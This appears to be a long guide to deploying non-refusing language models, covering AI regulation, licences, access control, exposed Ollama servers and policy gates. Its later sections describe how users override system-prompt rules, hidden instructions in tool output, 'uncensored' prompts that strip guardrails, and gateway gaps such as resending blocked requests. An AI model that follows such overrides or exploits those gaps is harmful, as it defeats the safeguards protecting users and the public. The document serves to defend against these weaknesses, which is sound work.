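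An organisation that stays well below the threshold may still become responsible for a model in two ways. First, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, responsibility may shift to a company that markets a modified model under its own name, however little computing power it used. Second, if a maker releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider, even if it has not changed the weights.

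### What the EU already enforces

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and added new prohibitions. The main dates are now these:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff; original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
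| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans covering non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm COBALT stresses that the amendments did not change when the transparency duties start. However, systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to mark the content they generate in a machine-readable way.

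Of the Act's provisions, the new bans deal most directly with missing safeguards. A provider may not market a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not market a system intended for another purpose if people can foreseeably and repeatably get such material out of it and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to produce the material. These bans will matter little for a text-only service until somebody connects the model to an image generator.

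In the preamble, the European Union lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as safeguards that could satisfy the rule. The list doesn't make refusal training compulsory, so a provider can rely on the other safeguards. It must show that they reliably prevent the outcome despite foreseeable attempts to get around them, so adding an untested filter is not enough.

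### High-risk uses: oversight and six months of logs

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers of high-risk systems will have to do. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must also monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

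The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, as far as they control them, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. A hosted service that retains no data by default, such as the one Abliteration advertises, is therefore a poor fit for high-risk uses.

None of this is compulsory before December 2027, and some systems may avoid it for longer. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. A private company could avoid the rules by leaving an existing system's design largely unchanged, but that is unlikely to suit anyone running a language model. Companies that want to prepare have little to work from.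 By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

### China's tests for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover an organisation that uses a model only internally. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

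The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but regulators rely on it when deciding whether to register a service. Its figures come from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003.

| What the operator must have | Minimum size | Test |
|---|---|---|
| List of blocked keywords | 10,000 | – |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | Of at least 1,000 sampled, 90% of answers acceptable |
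| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | Of at least 300 sampled, at least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should not refuse | 500 | Of at least 300 sampled, no more than 5% refused |

If each sample has exactly 300 questions, a service must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones, so an operator can't pass by blocking everything that looks sensitive. For a policy gate, this means a recall of at least 95% and a false positive rate of at most 5% on the regulator's kinds of question.

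The duties fall on whoever offers the service, so an operator whose model never refuses can use keyword filters and guard classifiers outside the model to produce the refusals. The operator should make sure that the assessors test the finished service, because the model would fail if tested alone.

A guard classifier made for Western companies probably won't be enough. The standard covers 31 risks, and the first group concerns "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power. A classifier trained to spot malware and self-harm has no label for much of this content. If a deployer objects to enforcing political censorship, its practical choice is not to offer the service in mainland China.

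### Chatbot and removal laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on what a chatbot must refuse. Some states require specific safeguards, and California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, is among the most concrete. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, internal research or a business's own operations.

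In California, the operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing the bot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. If users could reasonably mistake the bot for a person, the operator must tell them it is an AI.

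If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the bot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

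New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, likewise requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help, as well as reminders for both adults and minors. In both states, using a non-refusing model makes the duty harder to meet but doesn't change it. The operator still has to build crisis detection and a prepared reply, which vulnerable users need anyway. Legislators are revising such laws quickly, so an operator should check the current text before launch.

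Since 19 May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms that mainly host users' material to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The duty concerns publication, so a private text chat is unlikely to trigger it. A service that adds a public gallery for users' images would need a complaints channel staffed at weekends.

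### What a licence settles

A licence is the maker's permission to use a model, sometimes with conditions, and those conditions can differ within one family of models. Nous Research built the 70B and 405B versions of Hermes 4 on Meta's Llama 3.1, so Meta's licence and acceptable-use policy apply to them. It built the 14B version on Alibaba's Qwen3, which has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and no acceptable-use policy. A deployer that moves from the 14B model to the 70B model for better answers must also follow Meta's list of prohibited uses.

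Meta's policy forbids the licensee to use the model for purposes such as weapons development, malware or the promotion of self-harm, or to allow others to do so. Customers' misuse can therefore put the operator of a public service in breach. The operator should copy the prohibitions into its own terms of service and its policy gate, or it could lose the right to use the model. Makers often struggle to enforce such terms, as Özcan and colleagues pointed out, but a company with a public website is much easier to find than an anonymous downloader.

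A deployer using a model under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 is free of the maker's restrictions but must still follow the same laws as everyone else. The deployer may also receive less documentation, because the AI Act doesn't require makers of open-source models without systemic risk to supply technical documentation to the companies that build on them. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in an open-source licence but rejects limits triggered by the number of users. Llama's licence requires separate permission above 700 million monthly users, so it appears not to qualify as open source by the Commission's standard.

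"You are responsible" clauses, like the one on the Dolphin card, settle even less. At most, such a clause helps the model's maker if the deployer tries to blame the maker for a harmful answer. It can't take away the rights of an injured user who never agreed to it, and a regulator will look at the statute to see who owes a duty. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and explicitly bars manufacturers from excluding liability to injured people by contract. If a company builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim against the company but not against the volunteer who wrote the software.

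### The chat service and the log tool

In the EU, the company that built the public chat service without tools is the provider of the system. It must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI and mark generated text in machine-readable form. If the service remembers its users and chats about their lives, California's and New York's laws probably cover it, and the company needs a crisis protocol even if it ranks self-harm near the bottom in its threat model. To offer the service to the public in mainland China, the company also needs the keyword list and the question banks. It must comply with the model's licence everywhere.

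The company has far fewer duties for the internal log-analysis tool. China's measures don't apply because the tool isn't open to the public, and California exempts internal business tools. Under the AI Act, the company is probably both provider and deployer, and it must take measures to support its analysts' AI literacy. Since the tool generates text, the company should check whether the marking duty covers the tool's reports. Data protection law applies to any personal data in the logs, whether or not an AI model processes it.

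The tool's legal position would change if a manager started using it to see which employees work slowly, even if the model, the server and the network block stayed the same. Monitoring and evaluating workers is a high-risk use under Annex III. From December 2027, the company could have a provider's duties as well as the duty to inform its staff, assign trained people to oversee the tool and keep the tool's own logs for six months.

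## Controlling who can use the model

The company in the last example took on new legal duties because a manager used the log tool for a new purpose. That purpose might not be clear from his prompts, because someone could ask for a summary of what one account did on Tuesday either to investigate a break-in or to spy on an employee.

Security work has the same problem. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that finding a flaw in code takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. A non-refusing model gives the criminal and the security tester the same answer, so the deployer has to establish who users are and what they want the model for before they send a prompt.

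Refusals can partly make up for weak access control. If an unauthorized user gets into a service that runs an ordinary model, the model will still refuse some of the worst requests, but a non-refusing model will answer any request that the outer filters miss.

### Proving who someone is

Authentication shows that the person logging in controls a particular account. Passwords alone do this badly, because people reuse them and type them into fake login pages. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives approved security professionals models with fewer refusals, requires individual users to have a physical security key. This is a small device holding a login secret that nobody can copy off it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. A thief would have to steal the key or hijack a computer where the user has already logged in.

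Account recovery can undo these controls if an attacker can talk a help desk into resetting the login. OpenAI's support staff can't reset it, and a user with a saved recovery key still has to wait 48 hours. As a result, someone who loses every key may lose the account permanently. A company can make recovery easier for its own staff, who can prove who they are in person at the IT desk.

Organisations in Daybreak's higher tier must use single sign-on with a second login factor, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). With single sign-on, the organisation's central login system also controls access to the model, so an employee who leaves loses access to it along with their email.

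Identity verification connects an account to a real person. Anthropic's check, described in *Identity verification on Claude*, requires a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. This lets a provider ban a person instead of an email address, but it doesn't establish whether the person has a good reason to ask for attack code. To check the reason, a deployer can confirm the person's job with their employer or ask for the contract that authorises a security test and lists the systems it covers. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation's security capabilities and the defensive work they have planned.

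A user's purpose is the hardest thing to check. Users can easily lie about it, and a security tester with a real contract can still use the model to attack a former employer. A stated purpose is more useful when it is specific. For example, if a log tool required an incident number with every query, a reviewer could notice that a manager's queries didn't belong to any incident.

### Roles, keys and quotas

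A role is a set of permissions that goes with a job. Analysts might query the model, a few testers might also use it to write attack code, and administrators might manage accounts without being able to change the policy. Roles limit what a thief can do with a stolen account. People tend to keep their old permissions when they change jobs, so somebody has to review permissions every few months.

OpenAI advises companies to leave Daybreak off by default and switch it on only for the role that needs it. A deployer can go further and assign models by role, so that most staff use an ordinary model that refuses and only those whose work its refusals block get the non-refusing one.

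Software usually identifies itself with an API key, a long random string that it sends with each request. If a team shares one key, the deployer can't tell from the logs which member made a request, or cut off one member without cutting off the rest. Giving each user and project a separate key solves both problems. A thief can still use a stolen key, so OpenAI also checks that requests to GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, come from an approved network address. This stops a thief who finds the key in a public code repository, but not one who is already inside an approved network.

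A public website often sends all its customers' requests under a single key. It has to pass along an identifier for each, or the deployer can't suspend one customer without suspending the website. OpenAI avoids the problem by forbidding Daybreak users to resell access or build it into products for outsiders.

Quotas limit how much one user can do in an hour or a day. They slow bulk abuse such as spam and limit how often someone can reword a blocked request. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and each rewording is an independent try. The chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three tries and 92% for fifty. Real tries aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. They still suggest limiting blocked requests much more tightly than requests in general, since an honest user may need a thousand answers a day but will rarely have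 fifty requests blocked.

A quota does not prevent harm that requires only one answer. People can also get around it by opening more accounts, unless the deployer verifies identities.

### Taking access away

A deployer should be able to suspend someone within minutes, and the suspension has to cover open login sessions, keys and any agent the person has left running. OpenAI warns that changes to a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to apply. A script sending one request a second could make 900 more requests in that time. A deployer should measure how long its own suspensions take to apply before it needs one in an emergency.

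OpenAI can withdraw an individual's Daybreak approval if the account no longer meets the security requirements, and the user then has to verify their identity again. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This makes it harder for fraudsters to gain access by persuading staff, but it also gives honest applicants little chance to contest a mistake. An internal deployer should have a second person available to review suspensions, since a suspended analyst may be responding to an incident.

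### The server behind the gateway

These checks normally run in a gateway, which passes approved requests to the inference server, the software that runs the model. Anyone who calls the inference server directly skips the login, the quota, the policy gate and the filters, so the server must accept traffic only from the gateway.

The deployer can put the server on a private network and set a firewall to accept connections only from the gateway's address. The server should also require a credential that only the gateway holds, so that one firewall mistake doesn't open the model to everyone. The deployer can test this setup by sending a request directly to the server from an ordinary office laptop and checking that it fails. Staff are as likely as outsiders to find a way around the gateway, particularly if it is slow.

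Many people who run their own models have no gateway. Most of the evidence comes from scans for Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting can open it to the internet.

In 2025 Cisco searched for such servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and then sent them a harmless prompt with a known answer. It found 1,139 exposed servers, and 214 of them (19%) had models that answered without a login. The rest had no model running, though an outsider might still have been able to upload one.

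Cisco's count was low because it relied on Shodan's index and on Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel where the program accepts connections. Censys' *Ollama Drama* covered every port and found about 10,600 servers, 1,500 of which answered at least one prompt. More than a quarter weren't on the usual port. Cisco recommends changing the port to make a server harder to find, but the Censys result suggests that this works only against searches limited to the usual port. Cisco's other recommendations are better: requiring a login, restricting the network, limiting request rates and regularly scanning for your own exposed servers.

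*Silent Brothers*, a much larger 2026 study by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. That total is cumulative, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations, which is a better estimate of how many an attacker could count on finding again.

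More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool-calling support. SentinelLABS considers tool access combined with weak authentication the most severe risk, because an outsider could run operations as well as generate text. But the advertised support may only mean that the model can use tools, so the share of hosts with dangerous tools connected is probably lower.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used standard "uncensored" system prompts that tell the model to drop its guardrails. This is certainly an undercount, because the researchers could see only some of the prompts and an abliterated model doesn't need one. The Biggish's *175,000 open-source AI deployments exposed globally* reports that 25% of hosts revealed their system prompts and that 7.5% of those enabled harmful uses, which would be about 3,300 hosts. These figures deserve less weight because SentinelLABS's own write-up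 doesn't include them. By either count, non-refusing configurations seem to be a small part of a much larger problem with open servers.

An exposed server can also leak its legitimate users' data. NewMaxx (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, disclosed in May, that let outsiders read keys, system prompts and other people's conversations from the server's memory without logging in. The security company Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet at the time. A fix had been available since February, but the release notes didn't mention security, and many operators never realised they should upgrade.

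### Fewer refusals for verified professionals

Hosted providers now control who can use a model that refuses less. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of Daybreak. In a separate policy document, OpenAI says the tiers are based on the principle that more powerful or permissive capabilities need stronger vetting and monitoring.

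The table combines the current rules with a test from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which measured how often models responded to advanced requests such as developing a chain of exploits.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, companies, governments | Businesses |
| Intended work | Secure coding and general defence | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised attack testing, advanced vulnerability research |
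| Models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Also GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Advanced requests completed, August 2026 | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate hardly changed because the model itself refused nearly all the requests the filters would have blocked. The test therefore can't show how well the filters would work alone, as they would have to with a non-refusing model. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a Blue user doing routine malware analysis may notice a bigger difference.

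After approval, OpenAI says it continues to apply controls that include monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. It can still block requests that look high-risk or ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from both misuse and misalignment. Customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

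Other providers have similar schemes. Anthropic introduced three tiers for vetted professionals, while its generally available models block most cyber work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

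A deployer of open weights can copy most of this, including the defaults and the separate approval for the riskiest work. But the providers start with a model that refuses, so unapproved users get the cautious version. If a deployer runs only a non-refusing model, a mistake in the access settings gives everyone access closer to the Red tier.

### The "safety penalty"

In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) of Cisco's threat-research group Talos says he thinks security teams should have models that won't refuse them. The "safety penalty" is the friction that arises when guardrails meant for the general public block legitimate security work. Each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the job by hand, which slows the response during an attack. Attackers don't face this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco adds that open-weight models have mostly caught up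 with hosted models in reasoning, the advantage that once made the hosted models' restrictions worth accepting.

Bianco's main example is Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after its break-in. He calls that model "unconstrained", which is an overstatement, but the delay was real. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Bianco doesn't measure how much time a typical team loses to refusals.

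He does suggest that teams track their own refusal rates, which is a good way to decide whether a non-refusing model is worth the trouble. If analysts send 400 requests a week, the model refuses 2%, and each refusal wastes half an hour, the team loses four hours a week. That may not justify building all the safeguards a non-refusing model needs. A team that loses four hours on the first night of a break-in might reasonably decide the safeguards are worth building, and could keep such a model in reserve for incidents.

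Bianco wants the organisation, rather than its AI provider, to have the final say over what its AI may do. This is a strong argument for giving analysts an alternative to a hosted model, but not for relaxing control over who counts as an analyst.

### Honest people shut out, impostors let in

Verification favours applicants with paperwork. O'Shei argues that restricted access helps companies that can afford compliance contracts but leaves out the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies rely on. O'Shei names Cisco, where Bianco works, among the companies already using GPT-6 Cyber.

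Individuals can still apply for Daybreak Blue, and Riley reports that OpenAI is extending early access to its Astra model to individual researchers through that tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to customers on ordinary paid plans. But individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, where the difference in refusals is greatest, and Daybreak isn't available in every region.

Loosening the check turns away fewer honest applicants but lets more impostors in. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are impostors. A check that catches 90% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants admits ten impostors and turns away 495 honest people. A stricter check that catches 98% but wrongly rejects 15% admits two impostors and turns away 1,485 honest people. The stricter check therefore rejects 990 more honest applicants to keep out eight more impostors, or about 124 for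 each impostor. That might be reasonable for a model that writes working exploits and far too strict for one that explains malware.

Verification systems can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks for individual Blue accounts, removed access from the people affected and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It didn't disclose how many accounts were involved or whether any impostors had gained access. The error gave defenders who relied on those accounts another reason to have a fallback.

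A company running a model for its own staff can mostly avoid this trade-off because it already knows the applicants. It will have more trouble with someone like the manager with the log tool, who passes every identity check because he is who he claims to be.

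## Policy gates: turning written rules into decisions

A policy gate can stop a manager who has a valid login and the right role from querying the logs without an incident to investigate. If the written policy lets staff query the logs only for an open incident assigned to them, the gate can look up the incident number on each query and refuse the query unless that incident is open and assigned to the manager. Gates work well for rules like this, which depend on facts in a database. A rule like "no help with fraud" is harder to enforce because the system first has to determine whether a message is about fraud.

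### One request through the gate

Suppose a customer of the public chat service asks for an email telling people that customs will hold their parcel until they pay a fee.

The gate first identifies the customer and the project, meaning the application that sent the request. It takes both from the login session or API key and ignores any claims about them in the message. It then loads the policy that applies to the project and records the policy's version number, because the rules may have changed by the time anyone asks about the decision.

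The gate then runs the rules and detectors. Quotas and lists of forbidden terms are quick to check. A guard classifier takes longer and might label the parcel email "fraud". The deployer has to choose how much of the conversation the detectors receive. Databricks lets a policy function read a set number of turns. If an administrator has switched off multi-turn context, however, the function gets only one turn whatever the setting, and could easily miss a crisis that becomes clear over ten messages.

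The gate applies its rules to these results and chooses an outcome.

| Outcome | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The request goes to the model unchanged | Harmful requests that the detectors missed get an answer |
| Refuse | The user gets a prepared message instead of an answer | Honest users sometimes get no help |
| Rewrite | Software changes the request or the answer | The meaning can change |
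| Redact | Software removes items such as card numbers | It may remove something the task needs |
| Escalate | A person decides | The user waits |

Rewriting a message can do more damage than it appears to. A demonstration on Abliteration's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, softens an angry customer's threat to sue over a refund. A company that saw only the softened version might not realise that it could be sued.

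If the gate allows the request, the model answers and the gate checks the answer, since an innocent-looking prompt can produce a harmful answer. Streaming, where users see the text as the model writes it, makes this difficult. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy*, which connects a gateway to Microsoft's content filter, checks complete answers but lets streamed ones through unchecked. WSO2's gateway streams an answer only if every policy that reads it can work on one chunk at a time. A deployer that wants to check whole answers has to make users wait for them.

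Finally, the gate sends a reason code and the policy version to the audit log. The code should identify the rule, as FRAUD_REQUEST does. Abliteration's default codes, such as REFUSE, only repeat the outcome, so a reviewer can't tell from them which rule caused a refusal.

### Deciding and enforcing

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* separates the policy decision point, which decides whether to grant access, from the policy enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection. In Ping Identity's *API security gateway policy requests*, for example, the gateway queries a separate decision service about each incoming request before forwarding it, and again about the response. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes a free decision engine built for this arrangement. Software sends it structured data and gets a decision back.

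This separation lets a chat service and a log tool share one set of rules, and the deployer can test those rules without running a model. But NIST warns that an enforcement point can't apply policy beyond its location in the flow of traffic. For example, a gate in front of the model doesn't control an agent's later commands unless there is another gate in front of the tools.

### Why a system prompt isn't enough

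A user may be able to override a system prompt rule such as "never help with fraud", because a steerable model is built to follow instructions, including the user's. This is a weakness of prompt rules, even though they are much easier to write than policy gates.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how often models follow a system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it. In one type of test, the system prompt forbids a word and the user tries to get the model to say it. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When instructions hidden in a tool's output conflicted with the user's task, models kept to the task only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and firmer wording helped only some models. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, but even the best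 score would mean about 22 failures in every 1,000 conflicts.

Each of these tests used a single user message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) cites several studies in which models followed system prompts less reliably over longer conversations.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls reliance on such prompts "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends hard mechanisms wherever a rule is concrete enough for them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a security nonprofit's list of common risks, advises against using the system prompt as a security control at all. It says permission checks should be deterministic, auditable, and performed outside the model.

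A gate outside the model also keeps working when the model is replaced. *SOCpilot* (2026), which checks incident-response plans drafted by a language model, compares three ways to apply a policy. Guidance in the prompt leaves no repeatable audit trail, and its effect can drift when the model changes. A second language model used as a judge gives a structured verdict but may give a different one for the same plan next time. Fixed rules in code treat the same plan the same way whichever model wrote it.

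Most gates combine coded rules with a guard classifier, which is itself a model and can mislabel a message. But a user who fools the classifier changes only the label on that message, and the rule for messages labelled "fraud" stays the same for everyone else. The system prompt is still useful for things that are hard to code, such as tone, and a good one means the gate has fewer bad answers to catch.

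### Rules that software can apply

Policy as code means writing rules in a form that software can execute and people can review, test and track like any other program. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) uses a language model to translate written access rules into Rego, Open Policy Agent's language. It looks for six elements in each rule. In the log tool's rule, they would be:

- decision: allow
- subject: an analyst
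- action: query
- resource: the logs
- condition: the incident is open and assigned to that analyst
- purpose: incident response

The same policy sentence can produce different code on different runs, so the system checks that the code is well formed, compiles and passes unit tests. Code can compile and still express the wrong rule, so whoever wrote the policy should supply some of the test cases, such as one where an analyst's incident closed yesterday.

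*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automatically translates AI agents' written instructions into rules in Cedar, a policy language. Its field tests ran into problems because formal rules strict enough to constrain an agent can also stop it from working.

A deployer can write its rules as an allowlist, which names what it permits and blocks everything else, or as a denylist, which does the reverse. When an allowlist omits something it should permit, a user complains and the deployer fixes it, but the people who benefit from an omission in a denylist don't report it. Allowlists suit a tool with a few known actions, but nobody can list every acceptable topic for a general chat service.

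Rules can also conflict. One might permit analysts to read logs while another forbids anyone to read the personnel department's logs. In Cedar, a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit", so analysts can't read the personnel logs, even if someone later adds another "permit". Cedar also denies any request that no rule permits. ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* similarly ranks denial above human approval, and human approval above permission, but it allows anything that no rule covers. If a developer connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, Cedar blocks the tool, while ai-tool-guard lets the agent use it.

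### How Abliteration's gateway works

Abliteration's gate, Policy Gateway, is a commercial version of Hartford's composable alignment. It costs at least $300 a month, according to *Fix unpredictable LLM Refusals*. In *Policy gateway backend guide (bring your own policy)*, the company urges customers to stop selling "uncensored" and sell controllable behaviour instead.

The company's current technical documentation, which it revised in April and May 2026, gives each project one policy with four kinds of rule.

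| Field | Effect |
|---|---|
| `allowlist` | If the list has entries, a message must contain at least one of them or the gateway refuses it |
| `denylist` | Any listed term triggers the policy's chosen action |
| `flagged_categories` | Labels from a classifier, such as harassment, trigger the same action |
| `redact_pii` | The gateway removes personal data before the model receives the message |

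The gateway checks them in that order, computes a decision and applies the rollout mode, which determines whether the decision takes effect. In shadow mode it logs the decision but blocks nothing. In canary mode it enforces decisions on a random percentage of requests, and in enforced mode on all of them. The gateway then sends permitted requests to the model and runs a classifier on the answer.

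Matching terms is a crude way to judge a message. One of the company's sample policies has "credential theft" on its denylist. A literal match would block a teacher who wants a lesson on preventing credential theft, but not someone who asks for a fake login page without using the phrase. Another sample policy has "refunds" and "support" on its allowlist. A literal match would refuse the request printed with that policy, because it asks for a summary of "the refund policy" and uses neither term.

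Shadow mode, in which a gate logs its decisions without enforcing them, is a sensible way to find such mistakes before they affect users. With a non-refusing model, though, nothing else blocks harmful requests during the trial, so a deployer should limit it to staff traffic or keep an older gate in force.

Canary mode needs even more care. At 10%, the gateway enforces the policy on only about one request in ten. Each project has only one policy, so the other 90% of requests apparently get no enforcement at all, whereas a canary release in most software would leave the other users on the old version. The gateway also chooses at random again for every request, so a customer who resends a blocked message will probably get an answer. Because the mode applies to the whole policy, a deployer who wants to try out one new rule while fully enforcing the rest would have to test it in a separate project.

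Some checks cover only some endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests. The gateway runs the category classifier on prompts sent to the chat completions and messages endpoints. It checks prompts sent to the responses endpoint only against the term lists, so a policy that relies on categories would check nothing in them. Abliteration also offers a parallel set of endpoints without project controls. According to its setup instructions, every request made with a project's key goes through that project's policy, but its description of the parallel endpoints suggests otherwise. A customer should test this with a harmless term on the denylist.

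Requests can also name the project or policy that the gateway should apply. The deployer's server should fill in those fields and discard any values a user supplies.

### Where the company's documents disagree

Abliteration still publishes an older set of guides, which its *Developer Guides* index dates mostly to January 2026. They describe a noticeably different product.

| | January guides | April and May documentation |
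|---|---|---|
| List entries | Topics | Terms that the message contains |
| Personal data | Removed from the model's answer | Removed from the prompt |
| Order of precedence | Set by the customer in one guide, fixed in another | Fixed |
| Trial modes | Shadow and canary can run together on chosen applications | One mode for the whole policy |
| Log exports | Enterprise plans only | All plans |

The discrepancy over personal data matters most. *Policy Gateway Integration*, one of the January guides, describes a gateway that redacts sensitive data only in the answer, so the model still receives a patient's phone number. In the newer documentation, the gateway removes personal data before the model receives the message. *Policy Gateway Security & Privacy*, also from January, lists phone numbers and email addresses among the data the gateway redacts, but not names. It also limits redaction to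 when enforcement is active, so a hospital running a shadow trial would have had none.

It also matters whether a policy gate treats list entries as topics or literal terms. The sample policy in *Fix unpredictable LLM Refusals* has "Illegal instructions" on its denylist, which makes sense as a topic but as a literal term would catch only people who type those words. The current documentation's main list of categories also leaves out self-harm, although a sample request elsewhere includes it. The operator of a chat service needs to know which is right before launch.

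These differences probably arose because the product is new and changed faster than its manuals were updated. A buyer should still send test requests for every rule it relies on, and repeat them after each update.

### When a check breaks

A classifier can crash or take too long. MuleSoft's policy waits five seconds by default and then fails closed, returning an error instead of an answer. An administrator can set it to let traffic through instead, and the gateway then marks each response to show that the check didn't run. Routero, a smaller gateway product, fails open by default, so a deployer can't assume the default is safe.

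Failing closed costs money because it blocks harmless requests. The chat service from the earlier fraud example had five million harmless requests a year, and each wrongly blocked request cost 50 cents. If its filter is down 0.1% of the time, failing closed blocks 5,000 harmless requests and costs $2,500. Failing open would let through about two fraud attempts, and the filter would have prevented only $320 of the expected loss. If the filter checked only for fraud, the service should therefore fail open, unless fraudsters notice the outage and make many more attempts. In practice, the same filter usually also checks for sexual material involving children and other uses on the prohibited floor, so it should fail closed.

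Some failures that let requests through are less obvious. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, because otherwise one faulty rule among 101 could block every request. But if the faulty rule is a "forbid", a "permit" may let through a request that the "forbid" was supposed to stop. Cedar reports the error along with its decision, so the deployer's software can refuse the request, and it should do so when the faulty rule is on the floor. MuleSoft's policy forwards requests in unsupported formats without scanning them. The fail-closed setting doesn't block these requests because forwarding them isn't an error.

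Abliteration's automatic rollback is another way the gate can fail open. In one sample configuration, if at least 20% of requests over 15 minutes end in refusal or escalation, the gateway stops enforcing the policy for an hour. This protects customers from a badly written rule, but a wave of harmful requests would also trigger the rollback. With a non-refusing model behind the gate, it's safer to alert a person and keep enforcing the policy.

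### Changing the policy and handling escalations

Anyone who can edit the policy can switch off the safeguards, so the threat model specified a second approver. A sample policy in the documentation of Ripple, a financial technology company, requires two operators to approve a policy change. Each update must also name the revision it replaces, which should help prevent one editor from unknowingly overwriting another's work.

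Abliteration's *Policy Gateway onboarding checklist* tells customers to export the policy to version control after every change. It would be better for staff to propose each change in version control and load it into the gateway only after a colleague has reviewed it and automated tests have run. If they edit the live policy first, the change takes effect before anyone reviews it. In an emergency, one person should be able to tighten a rule or shut down the service alone, but loosening a rule should always require two people.

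Escalating a request works only if someone reviews it. Abliteration's samples send escalated requests to an email address, which does not ensure that anyone reads them. Aguardic's *Changelog* describes a fuller process, in which a company assigns each case to a named person, tracks it until it is resolved and records the reason for any dismissal.

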